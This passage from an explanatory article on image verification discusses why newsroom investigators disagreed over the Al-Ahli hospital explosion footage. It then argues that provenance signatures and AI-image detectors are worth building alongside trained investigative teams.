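Careful comparison still fails sometimes. After an explosion struck the Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, visual investigators at major newsrooms studied bystanders' videos to find out who was responsible. Some reached conflicting conclusions, and several organisations later amended their work. The investigators disagreed because the videos showed the explosion and its aftermath but not who had caused it, rather than because of AI fakes.

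Comparison also requires other footage or images. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* told CJR that far less footage was available from Gaza and Iran than from Syria or Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026. The work also costs money, and some newsrooms are cutting the teams that do it. The BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit, according to *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

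### Better tools or better institutions?

These facts support the complaint that technical fixes distract from weak institutions. Signatures on every Al-Ahli video would not have settled who caused the explosion. James Harkin, who directs the Centre for Investigative Journalism, says the real problem is the spread of half-truths, not fake images. Half-truths often come with genuine pictures, which would pass every technical test in this section. It also costs a wealthy platform less to announce a new watermark than to employ people to investigate what its users post.

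The complaint is less convincing as an argument against building the tools. Investigators need original files, and they could use a provenance record to check whether they had one. They can't examine billions of pictures by hand, so a detector with few false alarms can help them decide where to look. Van Ess has found that relying only on a detector usually fails, as does relying only on old-fashioned detective work. The tools help most when the people using them are trained to interpret the results, which is a reason to pay for both the tools and the training.

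It also makes sense to build signatures now because a newspaper can rehire investigators later, but nobody can go back and sign a photograph at the moment it was taken. If a war crime happens next year and the only phone that recorded it can't sign its files, historians will always have to judge that recording without a signature.
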